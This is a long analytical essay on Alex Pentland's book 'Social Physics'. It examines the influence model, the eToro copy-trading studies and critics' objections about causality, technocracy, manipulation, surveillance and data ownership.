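# Alex Pentland's "Social Physics" (2014): its claims, its critics and how it has held up

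## What the book argues

*Social Physics: How Good Ideas Spread* is a 2014 book by Alex "Sandy" Pentland, a computer scientist who ran the Human Dynamics Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab. According to a 2014 MIT News article, researchers there had been measuring human contact since 2001 with home-made wearable sensors and mobile-phone records, in settings from speed-dating sessions to entire cities. In the book, Pentland combines this research into one theory of how ideas spread and applies that theory to companies, cities and government. He had also helped found half a dozen companies, several of which sold the methods he describes.

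Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026) trace the phrase "social physics" to the early 1800s in a manifesto for a wider field, also titled *Social Physics*. They recount that the statistician Adolphe Quetelet used it for regularities in births, deaths, crime and marriage, and that Auguste Comte used it for a systematic science of society before he coined the word "sociology". In the extracts from the book collected in Service Science's *Social Physics*, Pentland defines it more narrowly as "a quantitative social science that describes reliable, mathematical connections" between the flow of information and ideas and the way people behave. He wants to study how a flow of ideas changes behaviour, much as physicists study how a flow of energy turns into motion.

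### Habit and its traces

Pentland starts from the premise that "almost all of our day-to-day actions are habitual" (quoted by the critic Nicholas Carr in Rough Type's *Big data and the limits of social engineering*) and that people acquire most of those habits by watching others, which he calls social learning. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic, associative thinking and slow, deliberate reasoning. In Pentland's account, people use slow thinking to choose their company, then absorb that company's habits through fast thinking, with little further reflection.

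Copying may also be sensible. Pentland cites mathematical models of learning in which the best strategy is to spend 90 per cent of one's effort on finding and copying people who seem to be doing well, and 10 per cent on private experiment and thought. That figure describes an ideal learner in a model, though a reader could easily mistake it for a measurement of what people do. For evidence of real behaviour, he cites studies of health habits, political preferences and shopping, and reports that in all of them exposure to what peers did predicted what a person took up.

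If most behaviour is habit, questionnaires are a weak way to study it, since people notice little of what they do by habit and remember it badly. Pentland prefers "digital breadcrumbs" such as call records, card payments and location fixes, which show what people chose to do. His group also used its own instruments, chiefly the sociometric badge, a wearable sensor that records who meets whom, how they move and how they speak. One of the group's data sets follows a small community of young families for about eighteen months, and another follows a university dormitory for nine. At a sales firm near Chicago, badges collected roughly a billion measurements in one month. In an interview with Social Science Space (2017), Pentland called such data "Nirvana" for social science, because researchers could for the first time continuously watch many groups carrying out real activities. The data can also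 cover whole countries. Brookings' *Social Physics for Better Life*, a short commentary promoting the book, describes a 2013 meeting at which 90 research organisations reported what they had learned about health, transport and government from phone records covering Côte d'Ivoire.

The data are rich, but even a billion measurements from one firm provide evidence about only that firm. Kertész and colleagues advise the field that a large sample reduces sampling error but does not correct selection bias, faulty measurement or confounding.

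Pentland believes these records show that the pattern of contact predicts how well a group performs, whatever its members are talking about. The publisher, Penguin Random House, advertises that researchers can make such predictions "with stunning accuracy" without knowing what was said. Pentland's own wording is a little more careful. In the passages that Service Science reproduces, he writes that levels of contact within a group predict up to half of the variation in group productivity, independently of content and personality, and that the pattern of contact is the largest factor in performance that a manager can influence. This explains much of the book's appeal to managers, who can do little about the intelligence or temperament of the people they already employ but can change who sits with whom and when everyone takes a break.

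### Idea flow, exploration and engagement

Pentland's central term is *idea flow*, the spread of behaviours and beliefs through a social network by social learning and social pressure. By an "idea" he means a strategy for getting something done, such as a better way to handle an angry customer. It becomes a "habit of action" once a person has absorbed it. A theorem counts as an idea only to the extent that it changes what somebody does.

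Idea flow has two components. *Exploration* is the search for new ideas among people outside one's own group. Pentland draws on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on weak ties: close friends tend to resemble one another and share the same information, so news usually comes from acquaintances. *Engagement* is repeated, cooperative exchange within the group, through which members sort through the ideas that exploration brings in and settle on common habits and norms.

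Pentland argues that a group needs both engagement among its members and exploration outside the group. A tightly engaged group that seldom looks outside becomes an echo chamber, where members hear their own opinions repeated and mistake the repetition for confirmation. Pentland blames fads and financial bubbles on this, and his main quantitative evidence is a study of traders on the eToro platform, who could copy one another. A group that explores without engagement hears a great deal but changes nothing because, he argues, information alone is a weak motivator. His example is a 2010 Facebook campaign that encouraged 61 million people to vote, where by his account nearly all the social influence passed between close friends who also knew each other face to face.

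In the MIT News article, Pentland says that people exploring should take in everything they can, "because there's really no cost to that", whereas a bad habit is very hard to remove once adopted. The group should therefore explore widely but adopt habits slowly. Since people have limited time for both, he suggests alternating between them, and points to bee colonies and ape troops that do something similar.

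He finds both traits in the "Bell Stars" research on exceptional workers. The stars had more diverse networks than their colleagues and built two-way relationships with experts before they needed their help. They also pushed their teams towards joint ownership of goals and schedules, while average performers thought teamwork meant doing their own part. The comparison fits the theory, but it cannot establish whether these habits lead to strong performance or result from it. People who are already good at their jobs may build wide networks because others want to know them.

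### The influence model

The mathematics comes from work that Pentland and his students began around 2001. Pan, Dong and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Dynamical Influence in Human Interaction*, a paper that Pentland co-wrote, set out the version that the book's mathematical appendix closely follows. At each moment every person is in one of a few states, such as "speaking" or "silent". Researchers cannot see the state directly; they see a signal, such as the loudness a badge picks up, and infer the state from it. The model then gives the chance of each person's next state:

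P(next state of person *i*) = Σ over *j* of *R*(*i*, *j*) × P(next state of *i*, given the last state of *j*)

The sum runs over everyone in the group, including person *i*. *R*(*i*, *j*) is the weight of *j*'s influence on *i*, and for each person *i* these weights add up to one.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. An office has introduced a new booking system, and one employee still uses the old one. Her own habits have a weight of 0.5 and would alone give her a 0.2 chance of using the new system tomorrow. One colleague, who has already switched, has a weight of 0.3 and would alone give her a 0.6 chance. A second colleague has a weight of 0.2 and would alone give her a 0.4 chance. Suppose her manager then moves her desk next to the first colleague's, and this shifts 0.2 of weight from her own habits to him.

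| Whose last state | Chance that she switches, given that state | Weight before | Product before | Weight after | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| First colleague | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Second colleague | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Total | | 1.0 | **0.36** | 1.0 | **0.44** |

The desk move raises her chance of switching from 0.36 to 0.44, although nobody has given her a new argument or improved the software. Pentland calls this "tuning" a network, which means changing how much people influence one another so that a behaviour spreads faster or slower. Tuning can backfire: if the first colleague had been a holdout with a corresponding chance of 0.1, the same move would have lowered her chance from 0.21 to 0.19.

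The weighted sum is a deliberate simplification. A group of 20 people with two possible states each has just over a million combinations of states, and a model that treated every combination separately would need far more data than anyone could collect. The influence model needs 400 weights and a small table or two for each person. Researchers can also estimate the weights from the signals alone, so they can infer who influences whom without a map of the network.

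The formula adds influences together, so it cannot represent someone who ignores one friend and acts only when two friends have acted, which is how Kertész and colleagues describe the spread of many norms, protests and technologies. This limitation fits poorly with the book's account of engagement, which relies heavily on repetition and reinforcement. Later research in the same tradition treated influence as more complicated. *Beyond Contagion* (2015) identified four distinct processes of social influence.

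In an early test on 23 people wearing badges, the influence the model assigned to each person correlated at 0.92 with that person's centrality in the social network. In their own test, Pan and colleagues used recordings of 40 four-person groups and tried to predict who would speak next from loudness alone. With one fixed set of weights, the model was right 45 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the task and on whether the group shared a room. Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time, and people manage about 50 per cent on similar tasks. The result is impressive for a method with no access to the words, but in one of the four conditions a much simpler rule, based on what had usually happened after the same speaker, did better (58 per cent against 45).

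The paper's main innovation was to let the weights switch between several patterns over time. Pan and colleagues report that switching "dramatically improves" prediction in complicated discussions, but their figures look more mixed. With three patterns instead of one, accuracy on the complicated half of the data rose from 56 to 73 per cent in one condition, barely moved in two, and fell from 77 to 65 per cent in a fourth. Switching was useful with estimates of flu across ten American regions. Without any information about holidays, the model detected a change in the pattern of transmission around Christmas, when distant regions began to influence one another more.

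Tuning a network, unlike predicting behavior, requires knowing whether one person's behavior causes another's. In the model, "influence" means that one person's next state depends statistically on another's last state. Moving the employee's desk in the invented example works only if this dependence is causal. She and her first colleague might tend to switch systems at similar times because the same trainer visits both of them, or they might have become friends because both like new software. In either case, the estimated weight between them would be just as large, but moving her desk would achieve nothing.

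Pan and colleagues say the most important limitation of their work is that observational data generally cannot show why two people act alike. One may have influenced the other, they may have chosen each other's company because they were already similar, or some outside event may have affected both. Knowing who acted first gives the researchers "greater (but not complete!) confidence". *Beyond Contagion* reports that at most half of a participant's contacts were at the same level on the trait in question, which is some reassurance that choice of company does not explain the results. But if a trait has four or five levels, chance alone would produce a share well below half, so the figure does not rule out a preference for similar people.

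### How far Pentland took the claim

The book's larger claims are less cautious. *A New Social Science*, Lee Rainie's 2015 review in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Pentland's ambition for "a causal theory of social structure" that would explain mathematically why society reacts as it does. Pentland applies the theory to cities, where he reports that a model of idea flow along social ties accurately predicts economic output per square mile, and that engagement is greatest in towns of up to roughly 100,000 people. He thinks the language of exploration and engagement can replace that of markets and classes. He also hopes that a society run on such data, with a "New Deal on Data" to protect individuals, would be better at avoiding market crashes, ethnic violence and political stalemate.

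Pentland's boldest figure comes from the interview with MIT News, where he speaks of "reasonably simple principles" that explain 80 or 90 per cent of the variance "in some cases". The article does not identify those cases. Explaining that much of the variance, a measure of how much cases differ from one another, would be extraordinary in social science. The book's figure for productivity is up to half. The correlation of 0.92 among the 23 badge-wearers does correspond to about 85 per cent of variance, but it is a correlation between two descriptions of a network, not a measure of how well anyone performed. Pentland was more modest elsewhere in the interview: "We're not where economics is yet", he said, and reckoned that getting there would take another hundred years.

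Rainie finds much of the case persuasive but doubts that the regularities hold equally for everyone. He wonders whether the models need adjusting for age, race and class, because those differences still appear clearly in other research. His doubt seems justified, since the theory was built largely on students, office staff and other people whom one laboratory could equip with sensors. Pentland has kept to the central idea. In *An Interview with Professor Alex Pentland* (2025), he described it as the realisation that human decisions depend on sharing information among cooperative actors, which he still distinguishes from the individual reasoning that dominates economics and policymaking.

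### Content, knowledge and reasons

The reviewer for the Stanford Social Innovation Review admired the ingenuity of the research but objected to the theory's central assumption. The reviewer argued that people are more varied and less predictable than particles, and that their interactions depend on what they say as well as who says it to whom. The structure of contact therefore explains only part of how people interact, and "physics" is best taken as a metaphor that holds only up to a point. The reviewer also asked whether social physics was a science or an ideology, since Pentland moves so readily from describing how people interact to proposing how others might arrange those interactions.

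The turn-taking experiment partly supports both sides. Loudness alone predicted the next speaker better than chance, so structure clearly carries information. But the experiment tested only whether the next speaker could be predicted, and whether the group then reached a good answer depends at least partly on what that person said. A dense, lively, well-balanced network can spread a false rumour as efficiently as a sound idea. In his subtitle, Pentland promises to explain how *good* ideas spread, but it is hard to see how anyone could identify them without looking at their content.

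In *Social Physics*, a critique named after the book, the Finnish philosopher Antti Hautamäki (2014) argues that imitation is an assumption of the theory, not one of its findings. He quotes Pentland calling it "a fundamental assumption" that learning from other people's example is a major and probably dominant mechanism of change. Researchers may be able to use data on who copied whom to trace how behaviour moved through a group, but not to explain why anyone changed. Hautamäki thinks they still need the older theories of motives and classes for that. He also notes that the word "knowledge" is missing from the book's index. Pasteur and Einstein changed the world by thinking of something new, and a method that detects ideas only once they have become common habits will miss such people.

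The charge about imitation is slightly too strong as a description of the mathematics. The influence model estimates how much weight a person's own past carries, and it can give other people a weight of zero. But Hautamäki is right that the model leaves out people's reasons. If the employee in the example switches systems because she has compared the two and found the new one better, the model records only that she moved from one state to another. Her comparison is included in the same 0.2 as boredom and accident. And because the weights must add up to one across the people under observation, the model cannot give any weight to a persuasive article that she read at home.

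Social physics, Pentland writes, rests on statistical regularities, "things that are true of almost everyone almost all the time", and focuses on social learning rather than individual thoughts and emotions. The model therefore gives probabilities and has no variable for conscious thought. He accepts that people sometimes break from common habits, but says the data show they do so only a few per cent of the time. In an appendix on free will, he adds that those who stress individual choice and those who stress social context are both right, but not about all behaviour all of the time.

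This is a reasonable defence against the complaint that he treats people as machines, but it is weaker on innovation. The first question on the book's first page is where new ideas come from, and the rare departures from habit that he sets aside are a likely source. Hautamäki accepts that these departures amount to only a few per cent but replies that they are "not a fact to neglect".

The October 2026 manifesto by Kertész and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, acknowledges some related problems in the wider field. It cites Pentland's book once, in a list of works on the field's modern growth, and does not discuss it. The failings it lists include "weak causal identification", "over-universal claims" and too little attention to meaning and institutions. Researchers, they write, have inferred social influence from behaviour that was merely correlated, and have mistaken a platform's users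 for a country's population. They recommend giving up the search for immutable laws of society and instead looking for regularities, with a statement of where each one holds. They also want every claim to be labelled as a description, a forecast or a causal effect. By that classification, Pentland's figure for productivity is a forecast, but his advice to managers needs a causal effect, which can be established only by an experiment or something close to it.

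## Critics on technocracy, manipulation and surveillance

Reviewers disagreed about the book, and several had mixed views. According to MIT News, Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker admired how Pentland had captured "the intimate social vibrations of office life" in numbers. Zaltz Austwick's Physics World review, *Social physics and antisocial science* (2014), called the book "an engaging and worthwhile read" but complained that readers hear only the success stories. Publishers Weekly liked the plan to protect personal data but disliked the analysis. Kirkus Reviews described the book as an attempt to justify "large-scale monitoring of individual behavior", and saw in it both "intriguing possibilities" and a potential dystopia worse than George Orwell's *1984*. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil called the book "awful" in a post on her blog mathbabe, *No, Sandy Pentland, let's not optimize the status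 quo* (2014), though she quotes the book only through someone else's review.

### Technocracy

O'Neil relied on Nicholas Carr's review, *The Limits of Social Engineering* (MIT Technology Review, 2014). Carr concentrates on Pentland's wish to stop describing society in terms of class. Pentland writes that political and economic classes are "oversimplified stereotypes of a fluid and overlapping matrix of peer groups", and that shared norms define a peer group better than income does. There is a decent argument for this view, since two people on the same low wage may have friends, habits and prospects with almost nothing in common, and a planner who knows whom each spends time with may help them more than one who knows only that both are poor.

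Carr grants that norms and peers may determine most of what people do, but he argues that forces such as history, politics, money and prejudice shape both the norms and the peer groups. Where people live, where they come from, what they earn and what they look like all limit their choice of companions. A model that starts from the existing pattern of influence takes the results of that history as given, so he says it will encourage planners to "optimize the status quo rather than challenge it".

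The influence model illustrates the problem, because its weights do not show why one person's behaviour follows another's. Suppose the cleaners in an office building hardly ever speak to the engineers. Researchers would correctly estimate a weight near zero between the two groups whether the cause was the shift pattern, a locked door or contempt, but each cause would need a different remedy.

O'Neil also imagines a company that trains a program on its own records to sort job applications. Women programmers there have often left within six months and have never been promoted, so the program discards women's applications, and nobody asks what drove the earlier women out. She contrasts this with orchestras that decided only sound should count, had musicians audition behind a sheet, and ended up hiring far more women. Neither case involves social physics, but a manager who reads that star performers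 have diverse networks could make a similar mistake by promoting people for having such networks, which would favour those whom colleagues have already accepted.

Carr goes too far if he means that network data must entrench inequality. A near-zero weight between cleaners and engineers is also evidence of segregation, and income statistics would miss it. Someone still has to decide whether to close the gap or work around it, and several reviewers thought Pentland was evasive about who would decide. Green (2017), in *Book Review*, a post on an Oxfam blog, quoted the phrase "we can build better social systems" and asked who "we" are, who decides who can join and what motivates them. Green called the book "a datacrat's dream". Zaltz Austwick suspected that Pentland discounts markets and class to avoid the issues that divide left from right. Lee Rainie, in *Issues in Science and Technology*,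 was more sympathetic. He thought it could be healthy for social science to look past class and race to peer groups, though he doubted that the same "laws" hold across age, race and income.

Pentland has since moved some way towards his critics. In *AI's missing ingredient*, he introduces business readers to an excerpt from his 2025 book *Shared Wisdom*. The excerpt includes two cautionary tales about planning by machine. In the first, the Soviet Union adopts Leonid Kantorovich's mathematics of resource allocation to run its economy, with disastrous results. Pentland blames models of society that missed its complexity and suffered from bias and "lack of inclusion". He overstates the role of the mathematics, since Soviet planners only partly adopted Kantorovich's methods. In the second, American banks of the 1980s replace neighbourhood credit managers with automated lending. By his account,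 this reinforced existing biases and lost what the managers knew about their communities.

The second tale closely resembles what Carr and O'Neil had warned about. Pentland still attributes such failures mainly to faults in the models and to who had a say in them, problems that better design could fix. Carr's objection that "politics is messy because society is messy, not the other way around" applies even to an accurate model, which would not settle whose interests should win.

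### Manipulation

Pentland wants to change behaviour as well as predict it, and critics are most troubled by his proposal to do this through peer pressure. Where a health scheme would normally reward someone for exercising more, Pentland would reward her friends. In a simple version, two friends receive a little money whenever she walks further than she did the week before, which gives them a reason to invite her out and to notice when she stays at home. He says his group's "main insight" is that, when rewards are aimed at peers, "peer pressure can amplify the desired effect".

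In *Social Physics Comes to the Workplace*, the sociologist Joseph E. Davis (2020) explains that an employer can adjust who is connected to whom, how strongly they influence one another, and how susceptible each of them is to new ideas. Susceptibility depends partly on personality. Pentland and his colleagues argue that software can infer personality from data on someone's social network, and that designers can then fit "change-inducing systems" to it. An employer can also show everyone how their peers are performing. Davis objects that companies are exploiting workers' trust and loyalty to one another. He adds that when peer pressure comes through software, the worker typically does not know which colleague it came from.

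Rainie reports a fear among sceptics that all this would produce a "hyper-'nudge' society" in which people lose some of their agency. Friends press one another all the time and hardly anyone objects, but payment changes what a person can infer from the pressure. If a friend urges her to walk more, she can reasonably conclude that he worries about her health or has found that walking does him good. If he earns money from her steps, his urging is much weaker evidence of either, and unless she knows about the money she will give his advice more weight than it deserves. Pentland thinks copying other people is sensible because their behaviour carries information about what works, so it should bother him that paid encouragement makes that information worse.

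Pentland's answer is mainly procedural. He and other advocates of workplace analytics advise employers to tell staff what they collect and to do some of the analysis by team rather than by individual. Openness would remove the deception in the walking scheme but not the pressure. It might add to the pressure, since a participant would know that staying at home costs her friends money.

Consent is a better answer, at least where people can easily refuse. Someone who joins such a scheme with her friends, knows the rules and can leave at any time is using social pressure on herself, much as people do when they announce that they are quitting smoking.

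Monitoring by an employer is harder to refuse. A 2018 essay in The New York Review of Books reports that American employees rarely manage to stop managers from installing monitoring systems. CIO's *Startup Humanyze's 'people analytics' wants to transform your workplace* reports that Humanyze, which Pentland co-founded to sell sociometric badges, takes pains to reassure staff about privacy before a rollout. That reassurance does not by itself give staff a right to refuse.

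The same New York Review essay describes two cases where employees had more power. In January 2016, journalists at London's Daily Telegraph found heat and motion sensors under their desks. Their union objected, and management removed the sensors. In German call centres, works councils have a statutory say over workplace technology, and the researcher Virginia Doellgast found that they had negotiated limits on using surveillance to set the pace of work. Staff there were less stressed, better paid and less likely to leave than staff in American call centres or in German ones without representation. These call centres also had strong unions and well-trained staff, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the limits, but it suggests that a business can run well when its workers have a real say over monitoring.

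Davis doubts that participation protects anyone. He argues that the method needs willing participants, so getting workers to take part is one way it influences them, and they learn to watch themselves as a manager would. This seems too sweeping for the mildest cases. One Humanyze client built a robotic coffee machine that used badge data to find groups that should mingle more, then drove over and served them lattes. Anyone could ignore the machine without affecting others, but when a scheme rewards a person's peers, each refusal deprives a friend of a reward.

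### The New Deal on Data

Pentland acknowledges that involuntary monitoring threatens privacy. He nonetheless thinks the potential rewards of a data-driven society "are worth the effort and the risk", in words that Kirkus quotes. To contain the risk he proposes a "New Deal on Data", which would give people three rights:

- to possess the data about them;
- to have full control over its use;
- to dispose of it or distribute it.

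Pentland would enforce these rights through what he calls "trust networks". A trust network combines a computer system that records the permissions each user has given with a contract that specifies what may and may not happen to the data. Anyone who broke the contract would face penalties. A commuter could, for example, let a transport authority use her journeys to plan timetables but forbid it to sell them to an insurer. Pentland also wants data to be available for public purposes such as this, so the scheme is meant as much to encourage sharing as to let people refuse. Zaltz Austwick thought a related idea, the personal data store, could be "nothing short of revolutionary". Users would keep their own records in it and decide who sees them and at what price.

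Carr found it hard to imagine internet companies giving up information crucial to their competitive advantage. He was right that they would not do so voluntarily, but legislators have since forced them to do part of it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right to obtain a copy of their data, to have it erased in some circumstances and to move some of it to another service. California passed its own privacy act in 2018. Pentland may deserve some credit for the European law, since his biography at MIT Sloan says he co-led the Davos discussions that led to it. The European Commission published its draft in January 2012, so any influence he had on the original proposal came before *Social Physics*.

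The law has not given people ownership of what companies infer about them. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, writes that people who download their personal information see "the stage, not the backstage: the curtain, not the wizard". The historian Keith Breckenridge quotes this line in *Capitalism without Surveillance?*, a critical review of her book, and agrees with her on this point. He explains that the valuable predictions come from comparing one person's record with those of millions of others, and that existing property law offers people no easy way to claim ownership of those predictions.

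Pentland's own science makes it harder for each person to control her own data. In a 2012 interview that Davis quotes, Pentland said that data can reveal a great deal about a person that nobody recorded directly, because social surroundings shape people so strongly. If so, a woman who withdraws her own records can still be partly visible through her friends' records, over which she has no rights. Data about the influence between two colleagues also concerns both of them, and a rule that each person controls her own data does not settle which of them may delete it.

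Zuboff rejects data ownership even as an ideal. In a 2019 Guardian interview, excerpted in BoffoSocko's *'The goal is to automate us'*, she asked what the point was of "owning data that should not exist in the first place". She compared data ownership to negotiating how many hours a day a seven-year-old may work rather than challenging child labour itself.

The comparison is persuasive for data that companies gather only to predict and sell, but much less so for data used to help the people they describe. Pentland replied roughly this way in Data-Driven Innovation's *Time to take back control of our data*. After the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data, he said that people heard a great deal about "evil surveillance" and forgot "the good side of data". He gave the example of a hospital patient who cannot remember whom she has met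 and is happy for medics to check her phone, because it protects her friends. He thought the danger lay in big national databases, which is a fair distinction but leaves big corporate databases largely unaddressed.

### Zuboff's case against social physics

Zuboff's larger argument is that companies began by gathering data to forecast behaviour and went on to shape it. They discovered, she writes in a passage on the website of the British innovation foundation Nesta, that the most predictive data come from stepping in to "nudge, coax, tune, and herd" people towards profitable outcomes. She calls the resulting power "instrumentarian". Risse (2023), in *On Surveillance Capitalism, Instrumentarian Power, and Social Physics*, defines this as power that uses technology to learn ever more about individuals, so that their behaviour becomes predictable and therefore a source of money. Zuboff distinguishes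 it from totalitarian power, which tried to remake people from the inside. According to a review in boundary 2, she sees instrumentarian power as an attempt to engineer only what people do, regardless of what they believe.

Zuboff's book presents Pentland as a leading theorist of this power. He also uses the word "tuning", and his theory sets individual thoughts aside. Zuboff compares him with the Harvard psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained pigeons with rewards and in his novel *Walden Two* (1948) imagined a community run on similar principles. According to *Behavioral Modification Theorists* (2019), a blogger's summary of her argument, she holds that both men would give the designers of a utopia the authority to impose their plan.

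This is weak intellectual history. Breckenridge says she fails to show "any meaningful intellectual links" between the two. Davis traces Pentland's psychology to Albert Bandura, who thought people learn by observing others and that attention and motivation affect whether they act on what they see. Skinner's behaviourism gave mental processes no such role. Skinner also argued that some things matter more than extending individual freedom, whereas Pentland wants to give individuals rights against whoever holds their data. The resemblance in practice is harder to dismiss. A manager can tune a network without considering why employees act as they do, just as Skinner studied pigeons without considering their reasons. Carr, too, calls social physics a variation on behaviourism.

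Breckenridge also thinks Zuboff greatly overestimates the technology's power. Machine learning yields provisional estimates, he writes, and Google's advertising still offers people products they searched for three years earlier. Zuboff's own first book, published in 1988, described workers who gamed and sabotaged the systems that monitored them. These examples count against her picture of near-total control. Errors can still harm individual employees, however, since a manager who wrongly infers that an employee has lost interest in her job may act on that inference.

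On remedies, Zuboff told The Irish Times (*'Privacy has been extinguished. It is now a zombie'*, 2023) that individuals cannot realistically opt out by themselves. She wants a "right to sanctuary", and hopes that recent European laws on digital services and markets will be steps towards it. Breckenridge would rather break up Google and Facebook as monopolies, which he thinks would be simpler than inventing a property right in behavioural data. He thinks privacy law can do much for people in rich countries, but warns that it will encourage companies to exploit weaker rules in Africa, China and India.

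Risse, a political philosopher at Harvard, describes social physics more kindly, as the potential of quantitative social science to put big data to beneficial use. But he argues that a good digital society needs more than rights, including human rights. It also needs a strong form of democracy and a theory of distributive justice. By that standard, the New Deal on Data has a gap, because an employee could own all the data her badge collects and still have no vote on her employer's goals for the badges and no share in the profits.

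### What *Shared Wisdom* keeps and changes

By 2025 Pentland was using Zuboff's phrase "surveillance capitalism". In the excerpt from *Shared Wisdom*, he attributes its rise, and that of Google and Facebook, to collaborative filtering, which targets people based on their own behaviour and that of similar people. He writes that it created echo chambers by showing people ideas that others like them had enjoyed. Algorithms that favour whatever is already popular then let a few attention-grabbing voices, or "dragons", dominate. Where access to data is extremely unequal, removing one dragon lets another take its place. His diagnosis implies that access to data should be spread more evenly, whereas Zuboff would stop much of the collection.

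Social learning remains central to Pentland's argument. In *How to Build a Flourishing Society in the Age of AI*, his own summary of the book, he says that a single successful role model in a neighbourhood helps all its children grow up healthier, and that communities have survived disasters by copying one another's successes. He now wants to hand control of government back to communities and to design public facilities so that people with different worldviews mix. Such facilities are meant to change who meets whom across a city, which partly answers Carr's charge that social physics can only optimise existing arrangements.

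He also pays more attention to what people tell each other. In 2014 he stressed that patterns of contact predict performance regardless of what people say, but in the new book he argues that the stories a community shares form its worldview and determine whether it can act together.

Generative AI worries him because people act on the stories they believe, and earlier AI could not tell stories. He fears that companies and governments will pick models biased towards their own interests and present the output as the truth. His claim that generative AI merely "plays back combinations of stories it has seen" understates what current systems can do, but his worry does not depend on that claim, since a system that can reason may be even more persuasive. He also thinks AI could help communities deliberate.

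Pentland reports that large experiments across the United States revealed "surprisingly simple ways" to reverse polarisation. He says the key is to minimise the voices of "influencers, politicians, and other power-seekers" so that everyone else can be heard. Someone would have to decide who counts as a power-seeker, and they might well include a community organiser with a large following.

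## Does copying other people pay? The eToro trading data

Pentland's best-known example comes from eToro, an online broker where amateurs bet on currencies and commodities and can look up one another's trades, past results and number of followers. Researchers can check whether copying someone on eToro made money, whereas in an office or a dormitory it is usually hard to tell whether copying someone was a good idea.

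Users can trade in three ways. In a single trade, a user makes her own decision. In a copy trade, she duplicates one trade that someone else has made. In a mirror trade, she chooses a trader to follow, and eToro automatically repeats all his trades with her money until she stops it. In the early 2010s users could start with a few dollars and bet up to 400 times their stake, so a price movement of 0.25% against them could lose them their whole stake.

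### Small gains from mirroring

In *Decoding Social Influence and the Wisdom of the Crowd in Financial Trading Network* (2012), Pan, Altshuler and Pentland analysed 5.8 million trades from August 2010 to January 2012. Just over half were single trades, nearly all the rest were mirror trades, and about 2 per cent were copies. The average trade lost 2.8 per cent, and only 16 per cent of users made a profit. But in euro/dollar trading, which made up 82 per cent of transactions, mirror trades made a small but statistically significant gain.

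That gain was fragile. Liu, Nacher and colleagues (2014), in *Prospect Theory for Online Financial Trading*, studied 28.5 million trades on an unnamed platform that closely matches eToro. Mirror trades there made money about 83 per cent of the time, but a typical winning trade gained 0.18 per cent and a typical losing one lost 0.9 per cent, so gains and losses almost cancelled out, leaving an average gain of about 0.03 per cent. Copies of single trades did worse than trades people made on their own. A high success rate was also a poor guide to whom to follow, because most traders who won less than 95 per cent of their trades lost money overall.

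Pan and colleagues also tested whether users picked good traders to follow. They simulated two portfolios, one following the traders with the best past returns and the other following those with the most followers. With the top five or ten traders, both portfolios made money and did about equally well. With the top 50, only the portfolio chosen by returns made a reliable profit, and with the top 100 neither did. Among the 300 most-followed traders, rank had little to do with performance except at the very top. Pan and colleagues suspected that users were following people because others already did.

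Copying single trades had a different effect. The share of single trades that bet on the euro rising was fairly steady from day to day, but among copy trades the variance of that share was five times as great. Copiers leaned further in whichever direction independent traders were leaning. In the paper's example, 60 per cent of traders bet on a fall and copying pushes the figure to 80 per cent, but this exaggerates the result, since the paper's own formula gives about 64 per cent. The paper attributes the larger swings to exposure to other people's trades, though excitable or uncertain traders may also have been more likely to copy in the first place. The paper's explanation has some experimental support. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025), a paper on automated financial advice, cites experimental work in which direct copying increased people's appetite for risk.

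### The 30 per cent claim and the tuning experiment

Pentland (2013) reported a much stronger result in *Beyond the Echo Chamber*, a Harvard Business Review article. He described almost 10 million euro/dollar trades made by 1.6 million eToro users in 2011. Some users traded almost alone, while others copied one another so heavily that the same ideas kept circulating. Users between these extremes, who drew on a moderate and varied set of traders, had returns 30 per cent higher than either group. He believed the principle held "for all kinds of decisions".

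The article gives no baseline for the 30 per cent. If isolated traders earned 10 per cent, "30 per cent higher" would mean 13 per cent. If they lost money, as most eToro users did, it is unclear what the phrase means. Many of Pentland's 1.6 million users may also never have traded with real money. Liu and colleagues counted about 3 million registered accounts on the platform they studied, but only 81,300 people trading with real money over 28 months.

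Pentland then reports an experiment in "tuning" the network. He and Yaniv Altshuler used small incentives to nudge isolated traders towards other people and over-connected ones away from their usual contacts. He says this raised the profitability of all social traders by more than six percentage points, "essentially doubling it". That implies a starting return of about six per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the tiny gains on mirror trades unless he was measuring returns over a much longer period than a single trade. The article describes no control group. It also announces that the two men had founded a company, Athena Wisdom, to apply the method.

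MIT Media Lab's undated *Tuning Social Networks to Gain the Wisdom of the Crowd* gives more detail and different numbers. Altshuler distributed $20 trading coupons to 500 active traders, and an algorithm matched traders to recommendations. Returns across the whole community reportedly rose to more than 10 per cent above those of people who traded without guidance from the network and 4 per cent above those of people who followed only the top performers.

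Neither comparison group is a proper control, because its members had chosen to trade that way. And if the coupons changed the whole community, no unaffected eToro users were left for comparison. A change in the currency market could have produced the same rise. Pentland also says in this account that users "aren't even aware" of how the researchers direct their attention, the kind of hidden influence that worried his critics.

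### The 2025 test

Joseph, Riedl and colleagues (2025), in *When Influence Misleads*, a paper that Pentland co-wrote, returned to eToro with data on 164,634 traders from April to October 2013. By then the platform's rapid growth had levelled off, and 73 per cent of these traders used mirroring. The paper reports average returns in basis points, or hundredths of one per cent:

| Traders | Trades | Average return (basis points) |
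|---|---|---|
| Never mirrored | All | +1.15 (± 0.94) |
| Mirrored at least once | All | −10.98 (± 0.41) |
| Mirrored at least once | Their own decisions | −6.88 (± 0.43) |
| Mirrored at least once | Mirror trades | −61.24 (± 0.98) |

The small profit among people who never mirrored may not be real, because it is barely distinguishable from zero and up to about 5 per cent of all trades may be missing from the data without trace. The loss on mirror trades is much harder to dismiss. Joseph and colleagues suggest that weak traders are more likely to turn to mirroring. That would explain some of the gap between people who mirror and people who do not, but not why people who mirrored lost so much more on mirror trades than on their own trades.

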